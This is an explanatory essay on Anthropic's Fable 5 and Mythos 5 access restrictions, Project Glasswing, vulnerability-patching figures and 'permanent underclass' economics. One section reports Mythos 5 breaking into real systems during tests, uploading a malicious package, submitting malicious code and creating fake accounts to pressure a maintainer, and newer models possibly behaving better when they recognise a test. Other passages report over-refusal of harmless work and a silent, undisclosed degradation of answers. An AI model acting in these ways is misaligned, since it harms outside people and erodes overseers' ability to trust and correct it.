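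The fallback sometimes fails outside medicine too. *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference* (2026) compared Fable 5 with and without the fallback on the same harmless reasoning problems. Without the fallback, the safety layer imposed what the paper calls "a sixteen-percent tax". With it, Fable 5 tied for the best accuracy of any model in the study, but 4% of cases still got no answer, usually because the fallback also refused.

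### The limit that users could not see

The hidden limit on frontier AI development, which had angered Howard and Neyshabur, worked differently from the other safeguards. When a request concerned a topic such as training systems for large models or AI chip design, Fable 5 would answer under its own name but give weaker help, instead of handing the request over to Opus 4.8.

The system card listed three ways of doing this. The system could alter the user's prompt before the model processed it, use steering vectors to push the model's internal activations in a chosen direction, or apply a small extra piece of training to change the model's behaviour. Anthropic expected to affect 0.03% of traffic, mostly from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Willison (2026) thought this was the first time the company had announced silent interventions of this kind.

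Anthropic's stated reason was that Fable 5 could speed up other developers building equally risky systems, possibly without equal safeguards. Anthropic's terms of service already forbade using Claude to build competing models. The company argued that enforcing this ban with technical measures would avoid helping the developers most willing to break it.

Nathan Lambert, a researcher who builds open models, sharply criticized the measure in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. Lambert accepted the visible filters on biology and cybersecurity as frustrating but consistent and within Anthropic's rights. However, Lambert called a model that "gets less intelligent automatically without notifying me" misaligned by definition. Lambert warned that the next step, which Anthropic had not taken, would be a model that quietly manipulated a workplace whenever it judged the work unsafe.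 Lambert also suspected that the limit had more to do with keeping competitors behind than with safety, and asked why Anthropic didn't use a classifier, as it did elsewhere.

The AI researcher Sayash Kapoor pointed out that if Fable 5 does badly on a test of AI research, an outside evaluator cannot tell whether the model failed or Anthropic intervened. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* argued that an AI researcher could never know whether a given request was affected, and so might never trust the model with research at all. Because the filter was hidden, it cast doubt on every poor answer in the field, including those it never affected, so the figure of 0.03% did little to reassure people. A visible filter that fired on 3 requests in 10,000 would have inconvenienced only the people who sent them.

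Others thought Anthropic had broken its own rules. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* pointed to Claude's constitution, which sets out how Anthropic wants the model to behave. The constitution says Claude should either help to the best of its ability or make clear where it is falling short. Goldman also quoted Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, who wrote that the policy greatly strengthened the argument that safety talk was hype to justify monopoly.

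Anthropic backed down within about a day. A spokesperson apologized and told Goldman, "We made the wrong tradeoff." Starting that week, flagged requests about frontier AI development would fall back to Opus 4.8 with a notice, like other flagged requests, and API users would get a reason for the refusal. Anthropic rewrote the system card passage on 11 June.

After the apology, Anthropic explained in a post from its ClaudeDevs account that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. It said an invisible one can have a narrower target and produce very few false positives. Making the limit visible therefore meant it would catch more innocent people, and the spokesperson warned users to expect this while Anthropic refined the new classifiers.

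For users this still looks like a good tradeoff. A researcher who gets a notice by mistake loses a few minutes and can try another model, but one who unknowingly gets bad advice by mistake might lose a month. Lambert credited Anthropic for the quick change but said it did not fully restore trust.

### How the safeguards changed after June

Fable 5 returned on 1 July with stricter guardrails. Anthropic had trained a new cybersecurity classifier to block the behaviour that had alarmed the government, and reported that it stopped the specific technique in over 99% of cases. The new classifier also caused more false alarms during routine coding and debugging. Programmers had been among the users least bothered by the June safeguards, so the July version inconvenienced a much larger group. That fits the July app reviews complaining that harmless prompts had switched users to another model.

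On 7 August, Anthropic made its biology classifier less restrictive. It had rewritten the rules the classifier learns from, asked experts inside and outside the company to comment, and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's testing, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%. A user who had been getting 20 a month could expect about 3 if their questions were of the kinds Anthropic had decided to allow: lab results, symptoms, schoolwork and much of clinical practice.

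Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked, with the newer Opus 5 now substituting for Fable 5. Anthropic admitted in the August post that Fable 5 "isn't yet usable for professional biology research and drug development". The update helped patients, students and doctors far more than the biologists who had complained the most. Those biologists would get access through a programme for approved users.

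Anthropic loosened the cybersecurity safeguards with version 5.1 on 1 September. In *Made with Fable 5.1*, it promised users of Claude Code about 60% fewer interventions per session. Part of that reduction came from a change of policy rather than better accuracy, because Fable 5.1 is allowed to look for vulnerabilities in software, but not to write exploits for them. The programmer with the login page might now get an answer from Fable. Requests for penetration testing, in which a security worker attacks a client's system with permission, still went to an Opus model. The 60% is relative to the earlier safeguards on Fable 5, which Anthropic had tightened in July, so some of the improvement may only have reversed that tightening.

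Anthropic describes these figures inconsistently. In August it applied the 85% to all biology-related fallbacks in its tests, but in September it applied it to harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine. The September announcement describes the 60% as a fall in false positives in one paragraph and as a fall in all interventions in another. Biochemists and penetration testers have reason to care which quantity the company measured.

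Two independent tests compared Fable 5 with Fable 5.1 and produced conflicting results. *GlobeBench* (2026) measures how well models can simulate environments, such as programs and games, in text. Fable 5 refused 80.21% of the items and Fable 5.1 refused 40.93%, nearly always because a classifier had flagged the item as cybersecurity. Fable 5.1 still refused 374 of 526 items about code, compared with 11 of 334 about games.

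*EnigmaForge* (2026), a test built on puzzles hidden in stories, found the reverse. The content filter blocked Fable 5 on 206 of 600 attempts and Fable 5.1 on 585. On the 14 attempts that got through, several of them on some of the hardest puzzles, Fable 5.1 scored between 0.91 and 1.00. The puzzles are harmless, and the cause of the jump is unclear. The result shows that a classifier can improve on average yet block nearly all of one kind of work, and the people who do that work find out only by trying.

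The basic arrangement stayed the same with version 5.2 in November. *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's product page for the model, still warns that the system will route many questions on biology and cybersecurity to less capable models. The safeguards now lower scores very little on a benchmark of scientific computing tasks, where Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2, which has fewer restrictions, scored 75.3%. They lowered scores more on a coding benchmark in September, when Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%. The two benchmarks are too different to show a trend.

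In most of Anthropic's apps, flagged cybersecurity requests still go to Opus 4.8, as they did in June, although Fable has since advanced two versions and Anthropic has released Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. Security workers outside the approved programmes therefore get roughly the help that was available in the spring, while colleagues in other fields get much better help than they did then. This gap has grown even though there are fewer false alarms.

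Switching to a lower-tier Claude model also avoids fewer refusals than it used to. Opus 4.8 had refused almost none of the medical questions in Okonkwo and colleagues' text tests, but by the autumn the newer mid-range models had active filters too. Opus 5.5 refused 41.36% of the items in *GlobeBench*, and in *EnigmaForge* the filter blocked Sonnet 5, a cheaper model, on 155 of 600 attempts. Switching to another supplier worked better. All 3,696 refusals by providers in *GlobeBench* came from four Claude models, and no content filter blocked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in *EnigmaForge*.

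## The unrestricted version and who may use it

Approved organisations could avoid most of the cybersecurity refusals by using Mythos 5. About 200 organisations were in the programme when Fable 5 came out on 9 June. By December, individuals with a paid plan and a photo ID could also apply, but only for the lowest of three access levels.

### How Anthropic chose the members of Project Glasswing

Anthropic set up Project Glasswing so that defenders could repair important software before attackers had a model as good as Mythos Preview. It committed up to $100 million in usage credits to the roughly 50 original members and other participants. It also gave $4 million to groups that help secure open-source software, the freely shared code that most other software depends on.

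On 2 June, a week before the public release, Anthropic announced about 150 more members in over 15 countries. Many of these members work in power, water, healthcare or communications. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), a successful attack on the code of any of them could be catastrophic. The company estimated that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cited a Financial Times report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had also received access.

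Anthropic's criterion was how much damage an attack would do, not who could pay or who had the most skill. It still favours large organisations, because few small companies maintain code that 100 million people depend on, though some volunteer projects do.

The US government was involved from the beginning. Anthropic was already discussing the model's offensive and defensive abilities with US officials in April, and it worked with the government on the June expansion and the release of Mythos 5. After the June shutdown, the organisations that the government approved got Mythos 5 back first. When Mythos 5.1 came out on 1 September, only certain US organisations could use it, and Anthropic said it was coordinating with the government to add others in the US and abroad. A foreign member admitted in June could therefore be a version behind its American counterparts.

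### From a closed list to an application form

Anthropic first widened access through a product called Claude Security. From 21 August, companies on Claude Enterprise plans could use it to scan their own code with Mythos 5 and receive a list of flaws and suggested patches. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) justifies this approach on the grounds that the riskiest behaviour happens when people can prompt the model directly, and someone who only receives a patch cannot ask for an attack.

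On 6 October Anthropic added Mythos to its Cyber Verification Program, which until then had relaxed the safeguards only on Opus and Sonnet models. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) acknowledged that the safeguards on its public models "block most cyber work" and that defenders need the best tools. The programme now has three tiers. The middle one takes its name from red teams, groups that attack an organisation's systems with permission in order to find the weak points. In early December, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) gave these terms:

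| Tier | Who can apply | Work it covers | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Responding to break-ins, analysing malware, confirming flaws | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised attacks, writing exploits | 75 | Two weeks, but running late |
| Specialized Access | Organisations | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | 25 | None |

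Anthropic reviews every application for the top tier together with the US government. Glasswing members moved into that tier without having to apply again.

This greatly weakens the complaint about approval, at least for defensive work. In June, a freelance bug hunter had no standard way to request Mythos 5. Since October, they have been able to apply from a Pro plan, though using Mythos on that plan costs extra credits. People on the Free plan still cannot apply.

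Biologists waited longer for the programme that Anthropic had promised them in June. By September, Anthropic had enrolled the first participants, again in partnership with the US government, and expected to open enrolment "soon". It told other biology and chemistry researchers that they would be limited to Opus models for now. Approval for security work doesn't remove the biology safeguards.

OpenAI has similar arrangements. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported in June that OpenAI was vetting security researchers and giving those it approved a version of GPT-5.5 with fewer guardrails. For biology, OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is open to select institutions with service agreements. OpenAI also asks applicants for biology access to show an institutional affiliation and a research purpose that fits the institution's mission,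 requirements that a scientist working alone would find hard to meet. Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026) reported that OpenAI announced subsidised access in September for water systems, electricity providers and local governments.

### The case for letting defenders go first

If attackers and defenders got the same model on the same day, attackers would have the advantage because they can use a flaw almost as soon as they find it. Defenders have to confirm the flaw, write a patch, check that the patch breaks nothing else, and then wait for users to install it. Anthropic reported in May that serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks on average to patch, and that the industry by convention keeps a new flaw private for 90 days. With a simultaneous release, attackers would have had much of that time to exploit unpatched flaws.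 A joint report by three security organisations, which CyberScoop described in June, concluded that defenders were "likely to be overwhelmed" in the near term by attackers using AI.

This argument supports only a temporary gap. In June Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. On that forecast, the head start on Mythos-level skills would end between December 2026 and June 2027, and keeping those skills from the public would then serve little purpose.

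The same argument for a head start applies to every stronger model, so Anthropic could make it again for Mythos 5.1, 5.2 and whatever comes next. Even if each head start were justified and short, people outside the programmes would always be one version behind.

### What the head start achieved

By 22 May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. All of these figures come from Anthropic and its partners, and outsiders can check few of them because companies often fix their own code without announcing it.

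Outsiders can check the open-source work, and it looks much less impressive. Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck went through Anthropic's public ledger of flaws that its models had found in open-source projects. He counted 217 flaws marked as fixed on 2 November, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). Anthropic had reported another 4,866 to the projects' maintainers, so about 4% of the reported flaws were marked as fixed. Garrity called this "a staggering failure" in VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

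That is too harsh. Anthropic (2026) counted 629 patched flaws out of 5,087 reported on the same date, or about 12%. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, explained that the counts differ because Anthropic included every flaw for which the maintainers have released a fix, even if they never answered the report, while Garrity included only ledger entries with the status "fixed". The larger number seems the better measure of repair, though users may not have installed all of those patches. Cornelißen also noted that the ledger omits the fixes partners made to their own software, which were a large part of the project's purpose.

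In early September, the ledger listed 2,096 flaws as reported to maintainers, according to *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026). More than half of the 4,866 were therefore added in the following two months.

Even by Anthropic's numbers, though, the backlog is growing. In May, dashboard figures on Openwall's security mailing list showed 97 patches for 1,596 reported flaws, which left 1,499 to fix (Openwall, 2026). By November, the share patched had doubled, but the number still to fix had nearly tripled, to 4,458.

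The delay comes mostly from a shortage of people. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) said in October that the company had found over 29,000 candidate flaws, of which people had reviewed only about 6,000. The company began sending more unchecked reports to maintainers who asked for them, which leaves the checking to volunteers. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool curl, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic as not being vulnerabilities. He rated six as low severity and had nine left to assess.

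AI-written patches could shorten the queue, but they are not yet reliable enough to do it alone. *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* (Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet) tested the vetted-access versions of ChatGPT 5.5 and Opus 4.8 on writing patches for six serious flaws. A patch counted as successful only if it closed every known way of exploiting the flaw without wrongly changing what the program did. Both models had a low success rate, often blocking some routes to the flaw but leaving others open. Six complicated flaws are a small and difficult sample, and the test did not include Mythos.

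The head start seems to have helped most in organisations that had staff to act on it. Over three weeks in the spring, companies used Claude Security to patch more than 2,100 flaws in their own code, over three times as many as open-source maintainers had patched from Anthropic's reports by November. The companies did this with Opus 4.7, a public model. Access to Mythos would probably have helped an overstretched volunteer less than another person's help would. Anthropic (2026) conceded in October that "we haven’t yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk", and offered free scans to open-source projects and on-site engineers to operators of critical infrastructure.

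Garrity also doubts that the danger was as large as Anthropic suggested, because attackers had exploited only 2 of the 442 published flaws credited to the company. But attackers were not supposed to have Mythos, and defenders usually heard about these flaws first. The count would be low if the policy had worked, so it can't show that a general release would have been harmless. Cornelißen notes that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, which may explain some of the sharpness of Garrity's criticism.

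### When the model did the attacking

The models' conduct provided stronger evidence of danger. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a set-up mistake had connected them to the internet. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in these four cases.

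In a separate incident in July, during a UK AI Security Institute test with internet access on and the cybersecurity safeguards off, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) says no harm resulted. This incident is harder to attribute to confusion, because when the institute replayed the scenario and told the model the target was a real, unrelated person, it attacked just as often. When asked separately, the model often said such an attack would be harmful. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" in its own assessment that month.

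These incidents support Anthropic's claim that the capability is real. A model that can get into companies' systems because of a testing mistake could greatly help someone who meant to break in. The incidents give less support to the idea that vetting users contains the danger. Government testers ran the UK test, and no check on their identity would have changed what Mythos 5 did.

Anthropic has since reported that Mythos 5.1 is significantly less likely than Mythos 5 to try to access resources outside its test environment. The institute also found that newer Claude models attacked less, but they more often said that they were being tested, so some of the improvement may come from recognising the test.

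### Objections to Anthropic as gatekeeper

Ben Thompson, who writes the business newsletter Stratechery, argues that a sincere belief in safety can also serve to justify commercial advantage. This charge is harder to answer than hypocrisy, because it could be true even if Anthropic's staff mean what they say. People who believe they are preventing a disaster may find it easy to approve of a restriction that also helps their company. These restrictions do help, since according to Axios, organisations spent two months lobbying for Mythos Preview, and selective access let the labs make money from models they considered too dangerous to sell openly while both were considering a stock market listing.

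Glasswing is unlikely to have been mainly a sales device, because secrecy about the model would have been cheaper than $100 million in credits, and a general release in April would probably have brought in more customers than a list of 50. This doesn't settle whether Anthropic restricts its models only as far as safety requires or a little further. One useful sign is whether the company gives up restrictions that are profitable to keep. The October tiers count in its favour, but the limit on frontier AI development counts against it, because it keeps outsiders from using Fable for work that Anthropic's own staff can do.

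Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded Google Brain and Coursera, objects to any party having the power to cut others off. The programme's terms give Anthropic such a power, allowing it to narrow or withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. A security company that has built its service around Mythos could therefore lose some or all of its access.

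The two sides want incompatible things here. Defenders can get a head start only if somebody can keep everyone else out, so anyone who accepts the case for Glasswing has accepted some kind of gatekeeper. Who it should be is still an open question. In April Anthropic itself suggested that an independent body, drawing on both companies and governments, might be the right place for this work in the medium term. Such a body could have less commercial interest in its decisions, but it could still cut people off, so it would answer Thompson's objection much better than Ng's.

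A third worry is that some people will fail the vetting by default, however honest they are. The rules bear this out in part:

- Small firms can qualify for Red Team Access with a single recent credit for finding a published flaw. Without that or a comparable credential, a firm needs a year-old business registration, public information about its services, at least two certified testers and evidence of recent client work. A new firm or a lone consultant would fail. Every applicant for this tier also has to confirm that it uses background checks, company-controlled devices and network controls, and work for clients needs a separate approval.
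- Independent researchers can get Defense Access but neither of the higher tiers, regardless of skill. A brilliant freelancer who writes exploits for a living gets less from Claude than a mediocre team at a bank.
- Applicants in some countries may fail because of where they are. An October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) listed the legal environment, the risk that someone might divert the capabilities and the risk that someone might compel access among the reasons for refusal. It named no countries.

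Anthropic would reply that the risks are real. A government can force a local company to hand over its access, however trustworthy the company is. But the applicant can't fix that, and hospitals and utilities in a country with a coercive government need defending as much as those anywhere else. Claude Security, which requires an Enterprise plan, lets organisations receive patches without being able to prompt the model. That looks like a sensible compromise for these applicants. Anthropic has published no figures on how many applicants it refuses or where they are based, so outsiders can't tell how often such refusals happen.

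### What a user outside the programmes loses

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model, so Anthropic's claim that Fable 5 matches Mythos 5 in sessions without a fallback is true almost by definition. It is of very little use to people whose work often triggers the safeguards.

Being outside the programmes matters less for security than it may seem, because outsiders also benefit when approved firms fix widely used software. Everyone who updated Firefox got Mozilla's 271 repairs, even without access to Mythos. A company that uses a better model for marketing or product design gains at its competitors' expense, whereas using it to secure shared software protects those competitors too. The clearest losers are security professionals who compete with approved firms for the same clients, and small organisations that have to find the flaws in their own systems.

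Biologists outside the programme lose more, because a drug candidate belongs to whoever finds it. In blinded comparisons, Anthropic's scientists preferred Mythos 5's molecular biology hypotheses to those of Opus-class models about 80% of the time. Its protein designers said Mythos 5 sped up parts of their work about tenfold. In outside laboratory tests, nearly half of the proteins designed with Mythos 5.1 to attach to a chosen target did so, compared with the 10–15% that Anthropic gives as typical for the field. Anthropic chose and reported all these results, and it gave no matching laboratory figure for Opus, so excluded scientists may lose less than the results suggest. But if the results are roughly right, a few selected laboratories spent the autumn with a tool that could help them make valuable discoveries first, while their competitors had no open way to apply for it.

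## Economic theory: what would make an underclass permanent

A laboratory that makes a discovery with Mythos 5.1 before its competitors may earn a lot from it. The competitors can still hire better people, look for a different discovery or get the same model a year later. They will stay behind permanently only if something stops them from catching up. Most people who wrote about an underclass in June 2026 didn't say what that would be, and they drew on two different theories.

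The capital theory holds that AI replaces human work, so income goes to whoever owns the machines. Under the access theory, people with better AI pull further and further ahead of people with worse AI. Fable 5's price and guardrails matter a great deal to the access theory but very little to the capital theory, the source of the phrase "permanent underclass".

### Where the phrase came from

The Swedish economist Gunnar Myrdal brought the word "underclass" into American debate in the early 1960s with his book *Challenge to Affluence*. *From 'Underclass' to 'Undercaste'* (1993) says Myrdal borrowed an old-fashioned Swedish word for the lower class. He used it for people who were unemployed, underemployed or unemployable because the economy no longer needed them. A review of *Challenge to Affluence* in The New York Review of Books explained that they would remain "permanently outside" because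 the market for untrained workers was shrinking and because people without wages bought little, which held back the industries that might have hired them. Myrdal wanted retraining and redistribution.

Many Americans had the same worry about automation. A 1960s essay in Commentary cited a government estimate that technology had eliminated over a million manufacturing jobs between 1953 and 1959, but noted that others disputed the figure. Unemployment then fell for most of the 1960s. In Grasping Reality's *READING* (2026), a newsletter post from the week after Fable 5's release, the economist Brad DeLong asked whether Myrdal's short-run forecast, though wrong, had identified the right long-run worry.

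By the 1980s "underclass" had come to mean poor people who lived on welfare although they could work. City Journal's *How AI Will Create a "Permanent Underclass"* quotes the economist Isabel Sawhill, who in 1989 listed crime, drug abuse, teenage pregnancy, illiteracy and joblessness as the underclass's hallmarks. Some scholars, such as the sociologist William Julius Wilson, still blamed economic change, but much of the debate was about how poor people behaved.

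Silicon Valley revived the older meaning, probably without knowing it. By 2025, a running joke was that you had only a few years left to escape the permanent underclass. Jayden Clark's online account helped spread the joke, and The New Yorker published an article about it that year.

Jasmine Sun explained the theory behind the joke in a New York Times essay of 30 April 2026, reprinted as *Is Silicon Valley building a permanent underclass?* (Sun, 2026). Believers think people have a limited time to build wealth before AI and robots can fully replace human labour, after which everyone will stay in the class they are in. Sun talked to more than 50 researchers, economists and policy experts (*Notes on AI, Labor, and China*, Sun, 2026) and reported that most economists and AI experts do not expect this to happen. But Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had warned in January of an unemployed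 or very badly paid "underclass" of people with "lower intellectual ability", which would grow as AI improved.

Sun traced the word "underclass" to factory workers whom automation had left behind in the 1960s. City Journal called that inaccurate. Myrdal's underclass did include more than factory workers, but Sun is right that automation was the cause. The people who complained about Fable 5 in June used the word in another sense. Most had jobs and a paid Claude plan, and they feared losing access to the best model.

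### How owners could stop needing workers

Whether income shifts from workers to owners depends largely on the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour. Capital here means everything used in production other than people's work, such as machines, buildings and software. The elasticity measures how readily firms replace one with the other when relative prices change. If wages rise by 1% relative to the cost of machines, and firms respond by using 2% more machines per worker, the elasticity is 2.

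Suppose the number of machines per worker doubles. Extra machines are less useful than the first ones, so what each machine earns falls relative to what a worker earns. With an elasticity of 0.5 it falls by 75%, and twice as many machines bring in half as much as before, relative to wages. With an elasticity of 2 it falls by only about 29%, and twice as many machines bring in about 1.4 times as much. If K is capital, L is labour and σ is the elasticity, and σ stays constant, then:

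capital income ÷ labour income is proportional to (K ÷ L)^((σ − 1) ÷ σ)

As capital accumulates, owners lose share if σ is below 1, which makes the exponent negative, and workers lose share if σ is above 1, which makes it positive.

*Capital in the 22nd Century*, a December 2025 essay by the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, illustrates the first case with a desert. A few people who own all the oases can charge a lot for water. If they all dig more, water eventually becomes so cheap that together they earn less than before, and everyone who drinks it gains. The essay argues that capital has mostly behaved like this, citing a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital does not easily replace labour in the US. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Brian Albrecht agrees that the elasticity is "well below one" in most estimates. Thomas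 Piketty argued in 2013 that inequality tends to grow through the generations unless something like a war or heavy taxation interrupts it. If the elasticity is low, that process corrects itself, because the capital that rich people accumulate raises other people's wages.

The next table shows how much the outcome depends on the elasticity if workers start with two thirds of all income, capital per worker grows 16-fold, and nothing else changes.

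| Elasticity | Workers' share of income afterwards | Wages | Owners' total income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 97% | 2.1 times as high | Falls by 87% |
| 1 | 67% | 2.5 times as high | 2.5 times as high |
| 2 | 33% | 2 times as high | 8 times as high |

Wages at least double in every row, so workers can lose half their share of income and still get richer. The calculation leaves out the possibility, important for AI, that a new machine takes over a worker's tasks outright and pushes wages down.

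AI could raise the elasticity above 1. As long as a necessary step in making a product needs a person, that person's time becomes more valuable as the other steps get cheaper, and workers' share of income might even rise. Once machines can do every step, adding machines can raise output without adding workers. In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, Trammell writes that labour's share falls toward zero in every standard model if automation goes far enough. He compares workers to Italians, who collectively earn less than the rest of the world because non-Italians far outnumber them.

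Trammell and Patel's argument holds even if some human jobs survive, as long as machines offer a close enough substitute for every job that people don't shift their spending to the human version as the machine version becomes plentiful. Nobody can know yet whether customers will behave that way, and Trammell and Patel make no claim about when full automation will arrive. The obvious objection is that people will always want human nurses, teachers and musicians. City Journal argues more broadly that human wants are infinite, so there will always be something else for workers to do, but this helps workers only if some of those wants still require a person.

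### Why the poor could not catch up

If everyone owned an equal share of the machines, it would matter little that owners got all the income, but ownership is very unequal. Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put it at 0.42 for US income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and well over 0.9 for shares in public companies. The poorer half of Americans own about 1% of those shares. Much of what they do own is ordinary housing, which is of no use for building or running robots.

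Trammell and Patel suggest that under full automation, the Gini coefficient for income might settle at about 0.95, even if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return. The highest ever recorded for a country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. The order of people from richest to poorest would also hardly change. An essay on the blog No Set Gauge argued this earlier, according to Scott Alexander's summary in Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*. Nobody could get rich by working or starting a company, because AI would do both, and everyone would have equally good AI investment advice, so every fortune would grow at the same rate.

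Trammell and Patel expect something worse, because the rich tend to save more and earn higher returns. Ordinary savers can't invest in some of the fastest-growing companies because those companies are private. Private firms' share of US corporate capital has grown from 8% in 2000 to 19%. Even a small difference in returns adds up. If one family earned 8% a year and another 6%, and both reinvested everything, the ratio of the first family's wealth to the second's would multiply by about 2.5 in 50 years.

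Their main remedy is a progressive tax on capital, coordinated between countries so that owners can't escape it by investing elsewhere. This would get harder as growth sped up. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries and one of them raises its tax, so all new investment goes to the other. The low-tax country would have twice as much of the investor's capital as the high-tax one after most of a decade at a 5% return, but in less than a year at a 100% return.

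thezvi, in *Dos Capital*, lists what the argument takes for granted. Humans have to remain the main owners of capital and be able to make sensible investment decisions, governments have to respect property claims of any size indefinitely, and there can't be much progressive redistribution. These are demanding conditions. If one of them failed the rich might not stay on top, but that wouldn't necessarily be good news for anyone else.

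Under the capital theory, access to Fable 5 hardly matters. If human work lost its value, a person with free and unlimited access to the best model would have nothing to sell, while someone who owned enough shares would be rich without ever having used AI. The X user who dated the underclass to 23 June applied this theory, which is about ownership, to a billing change that affected access.

The model's price could also matter as income for Anthropic's owners. In *AI Lets Novices Catch Up While the Biggest Gains Flow to Capital*, the Australian economist and politician Andrew Leigh (2026) warns that a few frontier providers could become "toll roads across the economy". He thinks AI might therefore make society more unequal even if it reduces wage gaps between workers. That depends on the providers keeping their prices well above their costs. In *The AGI Windfall Mirage*, abundanist argues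 that the lasting monopoly AI companies are racing for does not exist. Railways are an encouraging precedent, since most of the growth they made possible went to people who shipped goods on them, not to the railways' owners, as Trammell and Patel note.

### What a better model is worth over ten years

The access theory is easier to test with numbers, by comparing two hypothetical design firms of the same size, only one of which can use the best AI model.

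If the better model lets that firm's output grow 20% a year relative to its competitor's, the gap after ten years is 1.2¹⁰, or about 6-fold. If instead AI lets both firms double their output each year, but the competitor gets every new capability six months later, the competitor is always half a year behind on the same path, and the gap stays at 2^0.5, or about 1.4-fold.

| Time passed | Gap if the advantage compounds | Gap with a six-month lag |
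|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.2-fold | 1.4-fold |
| 5 years | 2.5-fold | 1.4-fold |
| 10 years | 6.2-fold | 1.4-fold |
| 20 years | 38-fold | 1.4-fold |

After a year, the lagging firm is worse off than the firm facing a compounding disadvantage, which is perhaps why a launch like Fable 5's feels so threatening. The difference between the two cases becomes clear only later.

The gap compounds only if the designer gains a new advantage every year. If Fable 5 made a designer 20% more productive once, the gap would stay at 1.2-fold. For it to reach 6-fold, the designer would have to gain another 20% on the competitor every year, either because the best model keeps improving faster than the competitor's model or because the firm reinvests its extra profits in growth. The competitor would also have to remain locked out of the best model the whole time.

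The lag case assumes that growth is steady and that the competitor eventually gets the same capability, can afford it, and can use it equally well. If output grew tenfold every year instead of doubling, a six-month lag would produce a gap of about 3.2 times. A fixed lag can therefore produce a widening gap while progress is speeding up. If output kept doubling every year, though, the lag would have to grow from six months to more than two and a half years to produce a sixfold gap.

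Most of what happened around Fable 5 looks like a lag. The Glasswing partners had a Mythos-class model two months before paying customers did, and the price fell in November. The wait for a cheaper model of equal ability can be measured. Molecular biologists and penetration testers outside the approved programmes are in a different position. The public model has kept improving for other people, but much of their own work is still sent back to Opus. If that continued for ten years, the compounding case would describe them better than a lag would.

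Shorter waits for a model would not reduce differences in how much of it firms can use. A firm that can pay for a thousand copies working around the clock will outproduce one that can afford ten, even if both get the model on the same day. Money then buys the equivalent of workers, so the capital theory applies again.

### How a short lead could last

Even a 1.4-fold gap can decide who wins when the winner takes nearly everything. A laboratory that finds a drug six months before a competitor can patent it, and the competitor may get nothing. Software companies can also gain from being first if their customers then find it expensive to switch. These advantages can last for years after the slower competitor has the same model.

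A head start could also turn into wealth. Say one of the two design firms uses its lead to save twice as much as the other, and then both get the same model and earn the same returns. If both reinvest everything, the richer firm will still have twice as much 50 years later. Today the poorer firm can catch up by doing better work. Under full automation it couldn't, so the advantage from a lead of a few months just before human work lost its value might last indefinitely. This is the most coherent version of the June fear, and it depends on both theories coming true, one soon after the other.

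A lead may be most likely to compound in AI development itself, because a better model can help its developer build the next one. If so, Anthropic's rule against using Fable 5 for frontier AI development could affect the distribution of power more than the subscription price does. The resulting gap would be between AI companies, though, and most users would not notice it.

An early lead in a market can also disappear, because the AI tools that helped a firm gain it can help a newcomer take it away. Shawn Wang, who writes about AI engineering as swyx, points out in *The only Permanent Underclass are the ones who believe it is permanent* that AI helps new companies reach large revenues faster than before.

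### Whether the rich could keep what they have

Scott Alexander doubts that a stable oligarchy is likely. In Astral Codex Ten's *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, he expects advanced AI either to destroy humanity or to make everyone enormously rich, with only "a tiny shoreline of possibilities that end in oligarch capture." Even under an oligarchy, he jokes, the worst case is owning a moon, since Amodei has pledged to give away 10% of his wealth. Alexander gives no probabilities, and relying on one man's charity is not very secure. But he is right that having a tiny share of an enormous economy is different from being poor.

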